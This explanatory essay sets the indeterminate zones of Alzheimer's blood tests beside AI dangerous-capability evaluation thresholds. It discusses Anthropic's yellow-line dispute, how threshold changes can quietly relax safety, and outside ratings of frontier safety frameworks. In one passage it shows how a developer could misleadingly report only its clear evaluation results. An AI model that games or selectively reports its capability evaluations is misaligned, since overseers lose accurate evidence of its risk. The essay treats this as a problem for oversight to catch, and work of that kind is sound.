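A test that leaves most people without an answer is of little use, so experts have proposed upper limits on the size of the indeterminate zone. Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease are the clearest example. They detect signs of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain, which doctors otherwise find with a PET scan or a sample of spinal fluid. America's drug regulator, the FDA, cleared the first such test in May 2025, for people aged 55 and over with symptoms. According to BioPharma Dive, the manufacturer's study of 499 samples confirmed 91.7% of positive results and 97.3% of negative ones, and fewer than 20% of patients had an indeterminate result. Outsiders can't examine these figures closely because, as *Ruling in, ruling out* points out, the FDA has not published its full review.

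The 20% figure is also a proposed limit, from the Global CEO Initiative on Alzheimer's Disease, whose recommendations appear in Schindler, Galasko and colleagues (2024), *Acceptable performance of blood biomarker tests of amyloid pathology*. Whether a test meets this limit depends on the study. In *Plasma phospho-tau217 for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis in primary and secondary care*, which covers 1,767 patients in Sweden, Spain and Italy, 12–17% had indeterminate results with the protein p-tau217 alone, and at most 10% did with the two-protein ratio that the cleared test uses. A later study of p-tau217, *Plasma p-tau217, quantified by the fully automated LUMIPULSE G platform, outperforms p-tau181*, found indeterminate results in 24–29%.

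A limit on the share of people in the indeterminate zone means little without a minimum accuracy, because a manufacturer could meet any limit by accepting more wrong answers. *Performance of Plasma Phosphorylated tau-217 in Patients* found that 27% of people fell in the zone when the target was 95% sensitivity and specificity, and about 61% when it was 97.5%.

An average can also hide a group for whom the test works badly. *Age‐related increase in plasma p‐tau217 in amyloid‐beta–negative cognitively unimpaired individuals* reports that 13.1% of people with neither amyloid nor memory problems fell in the indeterminate zone. That is well below the limit, but among those aged 80 to 85 the share was 32.5%. No more than 5% tested positive in any age group, so the zone was preventing false alarms as intended, but it meant many more follow-up tests for the oldest people.

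The limit on the share of indeterminate results should depend on the cost and availability of follow-up tests. If 1,000 patients would otherwise all need a PET scan or a spinal tap, an indeterminate zone of 30% still spares 700 of them. But if a region can offer only 100 follow-up tests for those patients, even a zone of 20% is too large, because it would require 200. Neither calculation supports a single limit for every clinic, although such a limit is easy to check.

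Laboratories also have to check that published cut-offs still hold for their own patients. In *Diagnostic performance of an automated plasma p-tau217 chemiluminescent assay*, researchers at a Chinese memory clinic set cut-offs for 95% sensitivity and specificity in two groups of patients. The cut-offs were 1.54 and 3.94 in the earlier group and 2.77 and 4.66 in the later one. A patient with a level of 2 would be indeterminate under the earlier cut-offs but ruled out under the later ones. The reference standard also varies between studies. *Blood-based biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, an Italian position paper, reports that studies have used thresholds from 13.5 to 24 on the usual scale to call a PET scan positive.

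### What an AI record would hold

An AI developer can't fill in a 3×2 table, because it has no models of known status for the two columns. But it can still account for every result, as the next table does for four of the tests Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4, using the ranges worked out earlier.

| Test | Rule-out cut-off | Result and likely range | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | 2.8x | 2.53x (1.8x–3.6x or wider) | Indeterminate |
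| Removing duplicate lines | 20% | 33% (21–47%) | Not ruled out; test retired as saturated |
| Real programming problems | 50% | 40% (perhaps 26–55%) | Indeterminate, though reported as below |
| Six short biology tasks | One for each task | Four clearly low, two high but perhaps inflated by leaked answers | Four negative, two invalid |

The developer should write down the cut-offs before testing, including a rule-in cut-off if the test has one. If it can choose between 40%, 50% and 60% after seeing a score of 55%, it can pick 60% and report that the model is below the cut-off. The developer should also record the version of the test, the tools the model had and the number of attempts, since changing any of these can change the score. The record should end with the action the developer took, so that readers can compare it with the action the framework required.

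Developers should also report dropped tests. Suppose a developer plans 12 tests. Seven scores fall below the rule-out cut-off, one falls above the rule-in cut-off, two fall in between, and two tests fail. The developer could truthfully report that seven of the eight clear results (88%) were reassuring, even though only seven of the 12 planned tests (58%) were. Under the equivalent of intention to diagnose, the developer would count the other five as tests that did not clear the model. A developer could also set a limit like the one for Alzheimer's tests, and treat a danger as not ruled out if more than a fifth of the planned tests give no clear result.

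Some details have to stay private, because published test questions can end up in training data and some biology results could help an attacker. This is a reason to withhold the questions, but cut-offs, intervals and the number of dropped tests reveal very little.

### The dispute over a yellow line

A 2024 disagreement over Anthropic's first policy shows why the record should also state each line's purpose. The 2023 policy set its ASL-3 threshold for self-copying at a 50% success rate on tasks described in an appendix. These tasks would take an expert two to eight hours, and the five listed were placeholders that would probably change. In its May 2024 evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic used five tasks and the same 50% mark, but called this a "yellow line".

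One critic concluded that Anthropic had turned the definition of a dangerous level into a mere warning. The critic accepted that no model had reached the original line, so Anthropic had not broken its policy, and that the line might well have been too low. But the critic argued that, if so, the company should have raised it through a formal amendment. An Anthropic employee replied that "yellow line" was just the staff's name for ASL-3 thresholds translated into test scores, so nothing of substance had changed.

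Another participant reread the documents and mostly agreed with the employee. On that reading, the red line was 50% on the whole class of two-to-eight-hour tasks, and the five tasks were only a sample of that class. The critic then conceded and corrected the public statements. In October, the critic wrote that the policy had been ambiguous but had not made the commitment in question. The critic also noted that another passage in the policy tied this threshold to the safety buffer, which supports reading the threshold as a warning. Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity that month and promised to clarify such points earlier in future.

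The concession settles the accusation that Anthropic had relabeled a threshold, but it leaves open a problem that the other participant noticed. Five tasks drawn from a class are no easier than the class itself, so a mark of 50% on them is not clearly below a red line of 50% on all such tasks. Counting one success in ten attempts as a pass makes the test more sensitive, but nobody had worked out how large a buffer this created.

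### Recalibration and relaxation

Raising a warning level can be recalibration, which keeps the same protection, or relaxation, which accepts more risk. Suppose better tools raise every model's score by 10 points. Moving the warning from 30% to 40% is recalibration, because the same models still trigger it. Moving it to 50% also relaxes it by 10 points. To tell the two apart, the developer has to run the old and new versions of the evaluation on the same models, as a laboratory would run the same samples on two NT-proBNP machines.

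Whether a change counts as recalibration or relaxation depends mostly on the reason for it. Evidence about the test supports recalibration, such as a finding that leaked answers have inflated the scores or a trial in which models above the line give people little real help. A competitor's release or a product deadline may persuade a company to accept more risk, but the company should then call the change a relaxation and defend it as one. The Chinese clinic's new cut-offs count as recalibration because the researchers kept the same 95% targets.

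The timing of a change to a line is the easiest thing for outsiders to check. A developer that changes a line after a model has crossed it should apply the old line to that model and the new one to the next. Otherwise even a sound correction looks like an excuse. The exception is when there is proof that the test was broken. The result is then invalid, and the developer needs a new test before it can clear the model.

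*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In one, Elon Musk's company xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final version without them. Whatever its reasons, xAI relaxed the framework by removing the thresholds, because a model could no longer trigger a warning by exceeding them.

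Google DeepMind's change is harder to judge. Version 2.0 of its framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" research. Version 3.0 compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. The company may apply the same standard as before, but outsiders can no longer check. Stelling and colleagues recommend a log that gives the reason for each change, and they credit Anthropic with explaining at length why, in 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause alone.

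### How outside raters judge the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known solutions.

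Thresholds were among the weakest areas. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". None scored above 10% for numerical safeguard thresholds, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. No company stated the probability and severity of the risk it would accept, and none showed that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk acceptable. In medical terms, the companies have given some cut-offs but not the target probabilities those cut-offs are based on.

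Vague thresholds may also be legally safer for the company. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and it is much easier to prove that a company ignored a 20% threshold than that it ignored "meaningful uplift". The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid precise thresholds unless it also requires them.

Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. Two of their criteria affect how large a margin must be: how often a company tests, and whether it allows for later improvements in tools and fine-tuning. On testing frequency, Anthropic scored 100% for setting both a time and a compute interval, and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for testing every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, but seven companies scored 10% or less. On later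 improvements, Anthropic and Microsoft led with 50%, and again seven companies scored 10% or less. Most companies therefore leave out information an outsider would need to check a margin.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, not how well those commitments work. A company could set its capability threshold far too high and still score well because the threshold is clear. The grading involves judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, so its lead reflects several commitments it has since dropped. Meta's written commitments scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's.

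The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, a broader assessment based on 37 indicators of companies' safety work, reverses that order. *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. No company does well in either assessment, but a grade for overall safety is little help in judging whether a particular warning level is in the right place. Outsiders would need the test records to judge that, and none of the 12 companies had promised to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference.
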